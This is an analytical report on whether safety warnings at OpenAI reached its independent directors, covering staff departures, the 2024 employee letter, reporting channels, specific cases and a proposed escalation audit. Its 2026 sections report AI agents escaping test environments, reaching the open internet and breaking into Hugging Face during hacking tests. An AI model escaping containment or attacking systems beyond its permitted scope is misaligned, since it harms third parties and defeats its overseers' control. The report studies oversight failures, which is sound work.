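Two of her statements helped OpenAI. She told the jury that, besides fearing that staff would end up at Microsoft, she had signed the November 2023 letter because Altman's return had seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". She also thought that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. A witness for Musk had no obvious reason to say this, which makes her criticisms of OpenAI more credible. The comparison is weaker evidence, because nothing in the reports of her testimony suggests she had seen xAI's work from the inside. Even if she was right, OpenAI could still have neglected work it had promised to do.

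Campbell told the court that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. A director who understood the research might have asked how many chips the Superalignment team was getting and learned that it was short of computing power. The board appointed an AI safety researcher, Zico Kolter, in August 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team.

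### What the departures can show

Several other safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman had also left by August, according to Fortune (2024). In September Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that half the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. His estimate is rough and may be biased, because he had been gone for most of that time and was one of the company's sharpest critics.

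People like Leike gave up senior jobs at one of the most successful companies in the world, which is a good reason to take them seriously. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their shares, so speaking out could cost them even more. Those agreements also make it hard to interpret the silence of others who left, because they may have been satisfied or may have wanted to keep their shares.

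But employees leave for many reasons. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, told colleagues that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research and that his decision was personal. Only three of OpenAI's eleven co-founders remained by September 2024, one of them on sabbatical, so the company was also losing people outside safety. Showing that safety staff were leaving over safety would require comparing their departure rate with that of OpenAI's other researchers over the same months.

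Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, gave a very different account of the company when he announced his departure. He expressed confidence that its AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", and praised Altman, Brockman and Murati. This would be strong evidence against Leike's account if Sutskever had still been working with the team, but Kahn's sources say he had not been since November. His farewell was probably courteous rather than frank, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and in October 2025 he stood by the view of Altman he had put in his memo.

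The views of the people who stayed are harder to learn. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of the Superalignment team, and some may have thought the company had sensible reasons for its choices, such as a shortage of chips or doubts about the team's methods. If so, they had little reason to tell a journalist. Kahn's reporting partly corrects for this, because some of his sources wanted anonymity for fear of losing their jobs and so presumably still worked at OpenAI. Even so, people who agree to discuss a broken promise are more likely to be unhappy about it than their colleagues.

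Lawfare went further than the evidence supports when it concluded from the end of the Superalignment team that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". OpenAI's leaders may have lost faith in one approach to that risk, or they may have given chips to the teams with the most influence, and Sutskever's team had little after November. Leike's resignation shows that he could not change their minds, but not whether any independent director had the chance to do so.

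## The employees' open letter and OpenAI's reporting channels

Three weeks after Jan Leike resigned, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a board safety committee formed a week earlier. It has since changed the committee and published two versions of a policy on raising concerns. The current version does not require anyone to pass an employee's safety concern to a director.

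### The letter of June 2024

By Time's count, eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Five former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, signed by name. The four current OpenAI employees and two other former employees signed anonymously.

Their anonymity suggests that they feared for their jobs. Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, but he said he had nothing particular to warn about, so he risked less. The letter shows that some OpenAI staff wanted a safer way to complain, but it doesn't show how many, and its thirteen signers were few compared with the more than 750 who had signed the letter for Altman's return.

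The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have little obligation to share that information. Employees were in a position to inform the public, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They said whistleblower laws offered little help because many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

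OpenAI staff had their own reasons to want a way to raise concerns outside the company. OpenAI did not drop its policy of cancelling the equity of departed critics until late May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

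The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares the person has already earned.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
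3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they can also go to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The most serious objection was to the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, who later testified for OpenAI, replied that disclosing a laboratory's secrets could itself be dangerous, and that the principle would give safety staff "carte blanche". He also worried that colleagues would stop including safety researchers in sensitive discussions if those researchers might publish what they heard.

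The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first, so "carte blanche" overstates what they wanted. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. In practice, the employee with the grievance would decide, which is what worried Achiam. A company that shared his worry had a good reason to adopt the second principle, because fewer people would have an excuse to go to the press if they had a trusted route to the board.

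### The hotline

OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors in March 2024, along with the results of the WilmerHale review. The hotline opened in April as the Integrity Line, which staff can use at any hour, according to OpenAI (2026). It had been open for at most two months when four current employees signed the letter. They may not have heard of it or trusted it, but it also fell short of what they were asking for.

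OpenAI's Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. "Certain issues may also be shared" with the board's Audit Committee. A report therefore does not have to go through Altman, but it goes first to people who work at the company he runs, and they have reason to be nervous if it is about him.

Employees also cannot verify the anonymity for themselves. In 2024 OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters, and in 2026 it added that it could not access the metadata that might reveal them. These assurances help, but the content of a report can still identify its author, particularly when only a few people knew about the problem.

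### The Safety and Security Committee

The board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of safety, alignment and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety procedures and could only make recommendations to the full board.

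This membership was reasonable for a review of procedures, since the people who ran the procedures knew them best. The committee would have been a poor group to complain to, though, because a researcher who thought safety testing was inadequate would have been writing to the chief executive and the people in charge of the testing. OpenAI's announcement did not invite staff to write to the committee.

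The company changed the committee that September on the committee's own recommendation. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter as chair of an "independent Board oversight committee", with D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone as members. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman was no longer on it. Taylor and the five employees were not among the named members either.

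The committee also gained the power to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. In September 2024 OpenAI described the committee as exercising this oversight "along with the full board". Five months later OpenAI (2025) wrote simply that the committee "has the authority to delay a release". The difference matters because Altman sits on the full board, so he can argue against a delay and vote on it if the committee needs the other directors' agreement.

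Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so Kolter and his colleagues still depend heavily on managers for information, as the old board did. But OpenAI also promised them "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams", which could give them the second source that Toner and McCauley lacked. This would work best if the directors chose which staff to meet and met them without their managers present. OpenAI has not said whether they do either.

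OpenAI has given one clear example of the committee's work. The committee reviewed the safety test results for o1, a model built to reason through problems, and the criteria the company had used to judge whether it was fit to launch. Altman still seems to have been a member at the time.

### The policy on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. It was the first leading AI company to do so, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises people in the industry who are thinking of speaking out.

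In that version, OpenAI (2024) divided complaints into two kinds. The company would investigate alleged misconduct, including breaches of law or company policy on AI safety, and take "certain categories", which it did not name, directly to the Audit Committee. Complaints about business or policy choices, including "research and product roadmap or launches", went to the teams responsible for the subject. If an employee thought a launch was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule, the concern would have gone back to the people planning the launch.

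OpenAI (2026) largely fixed this in a revision dated 12 January 2026. The revision adds a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in adversarial testing or launch procedures and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. Staff no longer have to show that anyone has broken a rule.

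OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions, but they can also take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance then consults subject experts. It can conclude that the right people have made or are making the decision, or it "may escalate" the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

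Compliance has to establish whether the right decision makers had sufficient information. This test is sensible for most disagreements because compliance officers don't have to judge the science. It works much less well for complaints about the decision makers themselves, since an executive who has misled the board may be the person whose approval Compliance would look for.

OpenAI also makes weaker promises about how it will handle safety concerns than about how it will handle misconduct reports. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks whether the team receiving it has a conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In its description of safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended. AIWI counts the deadlines among the main improvements but doesn't mention that OpenAI lists them only under misconduct.

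The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which could include an unpaid outside tester like Nathan Labenz. Its general definition omits former employees, who appear only in an appendix for the European Union. The signatories of the 2024 letter had wanted a channel for former employees too, and several of the people who have criticised OpenAI's safety work most openly had already left.

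OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This gives the signatories the channel to regulators they asked for, but not the one to an independent expert organisation. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

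| Route since January 2026 | Who receives the concern | Can it bypass the chief executive? | Must it reach a director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | A manager or colleague | No, if it only moves up through management | No |
| Report of misconduct | Compliance or another team, then an investigator | Yes, but there is no separate route for complaints about senior leaders | No; the company "may" notify the Audit Committee |
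| AI safety concern sent to Compliance or the Integrity Line | Compliance, with experts on the subject | Yes, unless Compliance sends it to senior leadership | No; Compliance "may" send it to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Briefing on a major release | The Safety and Security Committee | Only in part: Altman is not a member, but the company's leaders give the briefing | The briefing must; an employee's doubts about the release need not |
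| Outside authority | A regulator, the police or a legislature | Yes | No |

AIWI considers this the most comprehensive policy any leading AI company has published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the thirteen recommendations AIWI had made on the earlier version. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. But employees cannot appeal, and cannot go straight to the Safety and Security Committee if they think Compliance is wrong. AIWI also found no commitment to a separate process for complaints about senior leaders, or to regular reports to directors on how staff use the system. It says California law requires both.

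AIWI advises people with a serious concern to see a lawyer before they report it inside the company. It suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This evidence is weak because the figure would be just as high if over 90 percent of whistleblowers started by reporting internally. AIWI's legal argument is better, since the US Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, do not protect people who report only inside their company. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is therefore important to staff, but AIWI doubts that they could enforce it in court.

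### Warnings before the incidents of 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have used the Integrity Line, how many of their reports were about safety, or how many reached a board committee. The totals would be hard to interpret, since a small number could mean that staff have few concerns or that they distrust the line. The share of safety reports that reached directors would be more useful.

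The best evidence of what happens to warnings comes from employees who wrote to executives instead. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, broke out of their testing environments. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's reprint of the report, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

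The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone. But the messages are still a selection, since executives at a large company receive many warnings and people remember the ones that come true. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues.

The report does not mention the Integrity Line or any director, so it is unclear whether the two employees tried other routes or whether the executives told the board. If the employees wrote after 12 January 2026, the revised policy applied, under which OpenAI expects managers to "promptly escalate issues". The executives may have thought that the decision was theirs and that they had made it. Compliance might have agreed, since the employees had reached the decision makers and given them the information. The Safety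 and Security Committee could have asked whether the release date justified the risk, but only if someone had told it.

In a more encouraging case, OpenAI said in late September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. It is not publicly known whether the researchers went through the Integrity Line, the committee or their managers. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, so its response may not be a good guide to how it would have treated the same concerns in the spring.

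### When the committee heard about Hugging Face

In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed its role in July. In August, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's models had already reached the open internet from a test environment by 26 May, and that an internal team had noticed. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

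Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that a spokesperson said on 27 July that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee therefore knew about the break-in by then. No public statement appears to show when the committee first learned of it, or whether it knew about the escape in May before the break-in.

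The directors might therefore have known nothing for up to two months. They might equally have heard within a day and agreed with management that the tests could continue, which would raise different questions. The committee's minutes for May, June and July 2026 would show which happened.

Under the arrangements OpenAI described in 2024, a gap like this could have occurred without anyone breaking the rules. Leaders brief the committee on the safety of major releases and on monitoring after release. In May the models were still in testing, and the one that later carried out most of the break-in had not been released. Those briefings therefore didn't cover an escape during testing, though it fell within the committee's general oversight of model development. The directors could close the gap by asking management to tell them within a day or two whenever a model gets out of a test environment.

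### Contact with outside auditors

OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. It gave METR and another independent research group, Redwood Research, access to internal records. METR is about as close as OpenAI has come to the independent organisation that the signatories wanted, but OpenAI invited it to examine one incident and did not offer it to staff as a place to take complaints.

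According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, were among the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed that October. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang, the third, says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to it for recruiting and that IT had not acted on her request to remove that access.

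In its statement to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Its leak inquiry began after a September article revealed design details of GPT-6 Astra, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three researchers deny being the source.

Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, employees who deal with outside auditors cannot tell from its public statements what the three did wrong. They may decide it is safest to tell auditors as little as possible. That would also harm OpenAI, which has promised to embed outside assessors and will need its staff to talk to them. Publishing a rule on what staff may share with auditors, and through which channels, would remove much of the uncertainty without revealing anything about the three cases.

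On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, Financial Express reported. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, honour its promise about outside assessors and protect open discussion. They wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with their recommendations and denied that it was retreating from its safety commitments.

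That answer came the next day, in a note from OpenAI's research leaders. No director seems to have responded publicly, though Kolter and his committee may have replied privately or asked management for the evidence behind the dismissals.

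## Where each concern stopped: the cases compared

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 published their letter to the board, so nobody can dispute that they wrote it. Most earlier concerns are harder to trace. Some never reached a director, but Sutskever's and Aschenbrenner's memos and Labenz's warning about GPT-4 did, so "failing to reach the board" misdescribes several of the best-known cases.

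In the table, a concern counts as having reached a director only if that director did not work at OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all on the board and presumably knew about ChatGPT before its launch, so if they were included, hardly anything would have failed to reach the board.

| Case | Who held the information | Route | Did it reach an independent director? | What directors did | What happened to the sender | Evidence |
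|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Altman and the launch team | None | Only after the release, through Twitter | Complained strongly, by Zilis's account | Nobody sent it | Strong: three former directors testified, and Altman has not denied it |
| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Altman and the DSB | Altman told the board | Yes, but he reported three approvals when there was one | Toner asked for the documents | No harm reported | Moderate: insiders' accounts in one book |
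| India test, 2022 | Microsoft and some OpenAI staff | None known | Yes, but the directors found out for themselves | Unknown | Nobody sent it | Strong: Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then acknowledged a small test of an early version without prior review by the safety board |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | Altman | None known | Yes, but not from Altman, by Toner's account | Toner cites it as a reason for distrust | Nobody sent it | Strong on the ownership, weaker on what Altman told directors |
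| Labenz's warning, autumn 2022 | An outside tester | Friends who knew a director | Yes | One director asked the red team's staff | OpenAI removed him from the red team | Moderate: one first-hand witness |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo, 2023 | A researcher | Sent straight to directors | Yes | Apparently questioned management | HR warned him, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 | Strong on arrival; only his word on why he lost his job |
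| Sutskever's memo, including GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023 | Murati, then Sutskever | Disappearing email | Yes, all three | Voted to dismiss Altman | Sutskever lost his board seat and left in May 2024 | Strong on arrival; the contents rest largely on Murati |
| Letter about Q*, autumn 2023 | Staff researchers, according to Reuters | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: anonymous sources on both sides, and Toner rejects the story |
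| Superalignment team's shortage of computing power, 2023 to 2024 | The team and its managers | Requests to managers | No evidence that it did | Nothing known | Leike resigned | Moderate on the shortage, none on the board |
| Warnings about monitoring AI agents, 2026 | Two employees | Emails to executives | Unknown | Unknown | No harm reported | Moderate: the New York Times saw the messages |

The table can't show how often OpenAI's reporting failed. It leaves out concerns that reached the board without trouble, because nobody complains about those. For example, OpenAI says it told the directors about the early 2023 break-in to its messaging systems. The table probably also leaves out some failures. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports Toner's testimony that the board often learned of big developments at OpenAI from Twitter, but the press accounts give only one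 example, ChatGPT.

### Six types of failure

Several of the cases belong to more than one type:

- Nobody told the independent directors about ChatGPT's launch, the India test or the ownership of the Startup Fund.
- Altman gave them inaccurate information about the GPT-4 enhancements.
- Labenz, Aschenbrenner and Sutskever sent their concerns outside official routes.
- Directors received Labenz's warning and Sutskever's memo but, as far as the public record shows, did not verify them.
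- Labenz and Aschenbrenner came to harm after their concerns arrived.
- Nobody has established whether the Q* letter, the Superalignment team's shortage or the 2026 emails reached an independent director.

The usual complaint clearly fits only the three cases in which nobody told the independent directors. The difference matters because a rule requiring managers to report every planned launch would have covered ChatGPT but would not have helped Labenz. The director he spoke to already had his warning and needed a way to test it.

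Harm to the sender is the hardest type to establish, because harm that follows a concern isn't necessarily punishment for raising it. Aschenbrenner says HR warned him for writing to directors, but the red team's staff told Labenz he was removed for talking to outsiders.

Sutskever's case is even less clear. He lost his board seat and, by Kahn's account, his access to the Superalignment team's work. But as a director he had voted to remove the chief executive, which went well beyond passing on concerns, and Fortune noted that he later said he regretted his role. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He may have been tactful, since he still has a financial interest in OpenAI, but there is no good evidence that anyone forced him out.

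The directors who acted on his memo also suffered for it. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. McCauley testified that she and others on the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what the two men said.

### What the cases have in common

All three warnings that demonstrably reached an independent director went outside the official routes. A sender's chances of reaching one therefore depended on knowing a director or being one. These cases don't show that official routes fail, because the hotline opened only in April 2024, after all three warnings had arrived.

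The directors' dependence on Altman explains the cases of ChatGPT, the enhancements and the Startup Fund fairly well. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes McCauley telling the court that the nonprofit's mandate was to oversee the business beneath it and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question". But Altman does not appear in Labenz's account of being removed or in Aschenbrenner's account of the HR warning, and other managers had a part in refusing computing power to the Superalignment team. The directors depended on managers in general, and replacing the chief executive would not have changed that.

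Even a candid chief executive might not have told the directors about the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, wrote in May 2024 that he had promised not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, only to keep equity he had already earned. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back and that "I did not know this was happening", according to Fortune (2024). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was true, he could not have told the directors about the terms that were keeping former employees quiet.

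The cases also share a gap in the written record, mostly on the directors' side. Sutskever's memo survives as a court exhibit, Aschenbrenner's presumably exists in OpenAI's files, and Labenz says the director replied to him in writing. No public document shows what Altman told the board about the enhancements, or what any director asked after reading Aschenbrenner's memo. People who raised concerns have reasons to talk to journalists and podcasters, while former directors still owe OpenAI confidentiality. So it is easier to find out who raised a concern than what the board did about it, and the board may have acted in some cases where it appears not to have.

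### Subject and sender

The directors acted most forcefully on a complaint about candour. Most of the sections of Sutskever's memo discussed in his deposition concerned Altman's honesty and his treatment of colleagues, and four directors responded by firing Altman. Labenz's complaint was about safety alone, and it led one director to talk to the staff Labenz was complaining about. Aschenbrenner wrote about security, which apparently prompted some questions to management.

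The directors may have found candour easier to judge than technical risk. They reportedly felt they lacked the technical depth to assess the risks of GPT models, but anyone can compare two contradictory messages. However, the three senders also differed in rank. Sutskever was a fellow director with screenshots from a senior executive, and the independent directors had asked him for his evidence. Labenz was a stranger who telephoned or met one of them with an alarming story. If Sutskever had complained about GPT-4's safety controls at the same length, the directors might have taken that just as seriously.

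Rank also seems to have affected what the senders risked. OpenAI soon removed Labenz, an outsider, and formally warned Aschenbrenner, an employee, but no one is reported to have disciplined Sutskever or Murati. Sutskever's memo does say that Altman subtly retaliated against Murati. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the two executives could do more damage to the company by leaving than Labenz or Aschenbrenner could.

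Verifying a concern can also expose the person who raised it, as a director's questions to management may have exposed Aschenbrenner. Secrecy protected Sutskever and Murati until the vote, but it also kept the directors from getting Kwon's account of GPT-4 Turbo. Toner could ask for paperwork on the GPT-4 enhancements without this risk because she had no informant to protect. She was checking something Altman had told the whole board, so her request would have surprised nobody.

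### Did the directors ask too little?

A rival explanation is that the old board deserves more of the blame. On this view, its members were inexperienced, part-time and too slow to ask questions, and Altman's failures to be candid mattered as much as they did because nobody was checking.

Sutskever's testimony that an inexperienced board rushed the dismissal gives this some support. He also remembered seeing McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met. He believed Toner lived in Washington, D.C., at least part of the time and did not think she attended every meeting in person. Asked how well the two women knew the company's operations, he said they "seemed to have some familiarity" but that it was hard for him to assess.

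Murati was harsher, testifying that the way the directors handled the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

But most of this evidence is about November 2023, and a rushed dismissal can't explain why the directors heard about ChatGPT from Twitter a year earlier. Attending by video is also different from not attending, and the questions came from OpenAI's own lawyer, who had an interest in making the old board look remote. Sutskever's criticism applies to himself as well, which makes it more believable, but it also means that his long daily experience of OpenAI did not protect him from the mistakes he described.

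Some directors did seek information. Toner's request exposed the false count of approvals, and one or more of the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots. If Hagey's excerpt is right about the enhancements, inexperience can't excuse Altman's statement. A director who asks and gets a false answer has done her part, and she shouldn't have to audit every reply.

David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give his board complete and reliable information. He also said a board could not accept Altman's conduct over GPT-4 Turbo even if the model turned out to be safe. That second opinion rested partly on Molo's contention that OpenAI had released the model without a safety review. Murati's testimony contradicts that contention, but Schizer's general point about information does not depend on it.

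But Schizer also described a duty to evaluate the chief executive, which is awkward for the old directors. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and Toner has said that such doubts built up over years. Directors who doubt the chief executive, their main source of information, need another source well before they are ready to dismiss him. If Zilis is right that the board protested about ChatGPT, the directors had almost a year before the dismissal to ask for regular notice of releases and of the DSB's decisions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

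Some directors may have tried to act and been outvoted by directors friendly to Altman. But an individual director could still ask questions, as Toner did, and the director who heard Labenz's warning did not need a vote to ask for access to GPT-4.

Altman's conduct better explains the missing or false information about ChatGPT, the enhancements and the Startup Fund, while the directors' inexperience better explains how they handled Labenz's warning and Sutskever's memo. Neither is needed to explain the Superalignment team's shortage of chips, since managers can turn down requests for scarce chips without deceiving anyone, and a diligent director could easily miss the shortage. The minutes and the directors' emails from 2022 and 2023 would show how much the directors asked and what answers they received, and so how much of the record each explanation accounts for.

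## What an auditor of escalation would check

An auditor who could read OpenAI's minutes and emails could settle several of these disputes and check whether concerns reach the directors now. Toner made a similar proposal in a 2024 TED talk, calling for "AI auditors" so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*. She was talking mainly about what AI systems can do and how companies manage the risks. An auditor of escalation has the narrower job of finding out whether information about those risks reaches people who can act on it. Most of this work needs little expertise in AI, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a concern is correct.

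The auditor would first need the directors' written list of what they expect to hear about, such as planned releases, outside tests, security breaches and complaints about senior leaders. The old board apparently had no such list. If the current directors also lack one, the auditor should report that before testing anything else.

### A test for each type of failure

| Type of failure | Record to request | Result that counts as a failure |
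|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the directors | Every release, outside test and incident, with the date it first appears in the board's papers | An item that is missing, or that appears only after the event |
| The directors received false information | The review panel's decisions, and the papers or notes showing what the board heard | A difference that makes a review look more complete than it was |
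| The sender went around the official routes | Private messages to directors, and the sender's reasons | The official route led back to the people the sender was complaining about |
| The directors did not verify a concern | Their notes and the evidence they gathered | The only answers came from the people complained about |
| The sender came to harm | Discipline and dismissal files for people who had raised concerns | The concern influenced the decision, or the file gives no dated reason |
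| Nobody can establish whether a concern arrived | The log of concerns, its edit history and the directors' receipts | No receipt, or an entry that managers could alter |

The auditor should compile a list of releases and tests from public announcements, customers and partners such as Microsoft before asking OpenAI for its own. If managers supply the only list, it will probably omit any test they forgot to report to the directors, so comparing it with the board's records won't reveal the omission.

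For the GPT-4 enhancements, the auditor would have compared the three approvals that Altman reportedly claimed with the one that the deployment safety board (DSB) gave. That comparison requires a record of what he told the directors. If he told them aloud and the minutes mention only "an update on safety", the auditor cannot make it. Any approval that managers report to the board without attaching the panel's decision should therefore fail the test, even if the report later proves accurate.

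Concerns can also be altered before they reach the board. The auditor would check who can edit or close entries in the system behind the Integrity Line, OpenAI's anonymous hotline, and compare several employees' original reports with the versions directors received. Some editing is legitimate, because a report may contain details that identify its sender. An edit is a failure if it removes a claim, name or date that would have changed a director's response, or if someone named in the concern could have made it.

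The auditor should interview each independent director alone, before the director sees any documents. Questions about particular events work best, such as how the director first heard of a release and whom they asked about it. The auditor should also ask whether anyone has approached the director privately, since Labenz and Aschenbrenner both went to individual directors. A warning known to only one director has not reached the board. A director who can't name an employee below executive level they have discussed safety with in the past year probably has no source of safety information besides the executives.

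Judging by the public record, the director who heard Labenz's warning and the directors who acted on Sutskever's memo would all fail an audit of whether they verified what they were told. Directors deserve some leeway when checking a claim might expose the person who raised it, provided they write down why they held back.

### Dismissals and exit agreements

To test for retaliation, the auditor would list everyone who had raised a serious concern in the previous two years and everyone whom the company had disciplined, dismissed or cut off from its systems, then read the files of the people on both lists. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the law should presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report. That would have covered the HR warning that Aschenbrenner received within days of writing to directors,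 but not his dismissal the following April. The legal window has to be short because it presumes guilt, but an auditor can use a longer one to choose which files to read.

The dates in a file matter most. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The paper says almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, but an auditor could see when the accusation was made, who opened the investigation and whether they knew of her objections. An accusation on file before she objected would support OpenAI's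 account, but an investigation opened only afterwards would need more explanation.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, offers a standard for the harder cases. An employee who sues must show that raising a protected concern was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, and the employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway (AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Aschenbrenner says he was dismissed rather than given a second warning because he had already been warned over his memo. If so, the memo contributed to his dismissal. Under this standard, OpenAI would have needed to show that it dismissed people with clean records for similar leaks.

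The auditor should also read the agreements that departing employees signed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. An agreement fails the check if it could stop a former employee from writing to a director or a regulator, even if the company has never enforced it.

### What a sample of 22 can show

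A large company may have too many concerns to trace one by one. Suppose that the log contains several hundred serious ones and that 10 percent of them never reached the board. If the auditor picks one at random, there is a 90 percent chance that it arrived. The chance that 22 random picks all arrived is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, which is about 0.10. The chance of finding at least one lost concern is therefore:

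1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

Twenty-one picks would give 89 percent, so 22 is the smallest sample that reaches 90. A company that loses fewer concerns is much harder to catch:

| Share of concerns that never arrive | Chance that a sample of 22 contains one | Sample needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 99 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 22 |
| 5 percent | 68 percent | 45 |
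| 1 percent | 20 percent | 230 |

Finding no lost concerns among the 22 would be weak evidence that the company rarely loses them. A company that loses one serious concern in twenty would still produce that result about a third of the time, and the one it loses could be the most important of the year. Finding one lost concern would not establish the rate either, since that result is compatible with a loss rate below 1 percent or above 20 percent. The auditor would learn more by finding out who had the lost concern last and why it stopped there.

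If the log listed only 40 serious concerns, the auditor might as well read them all rather than a sample. OpenAI has not published how many it receives.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from every serious concern, but the company decides which concerns are serious. Under OpenAI's current policy, Compliance can end a review if it finds that the right people have already made the decision. The auditor should separately sample the concerns that Compliance closed without sending them to a director. Otherwise a company could improve its score by classifying awkward concerns as minor.

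### Working back from known events

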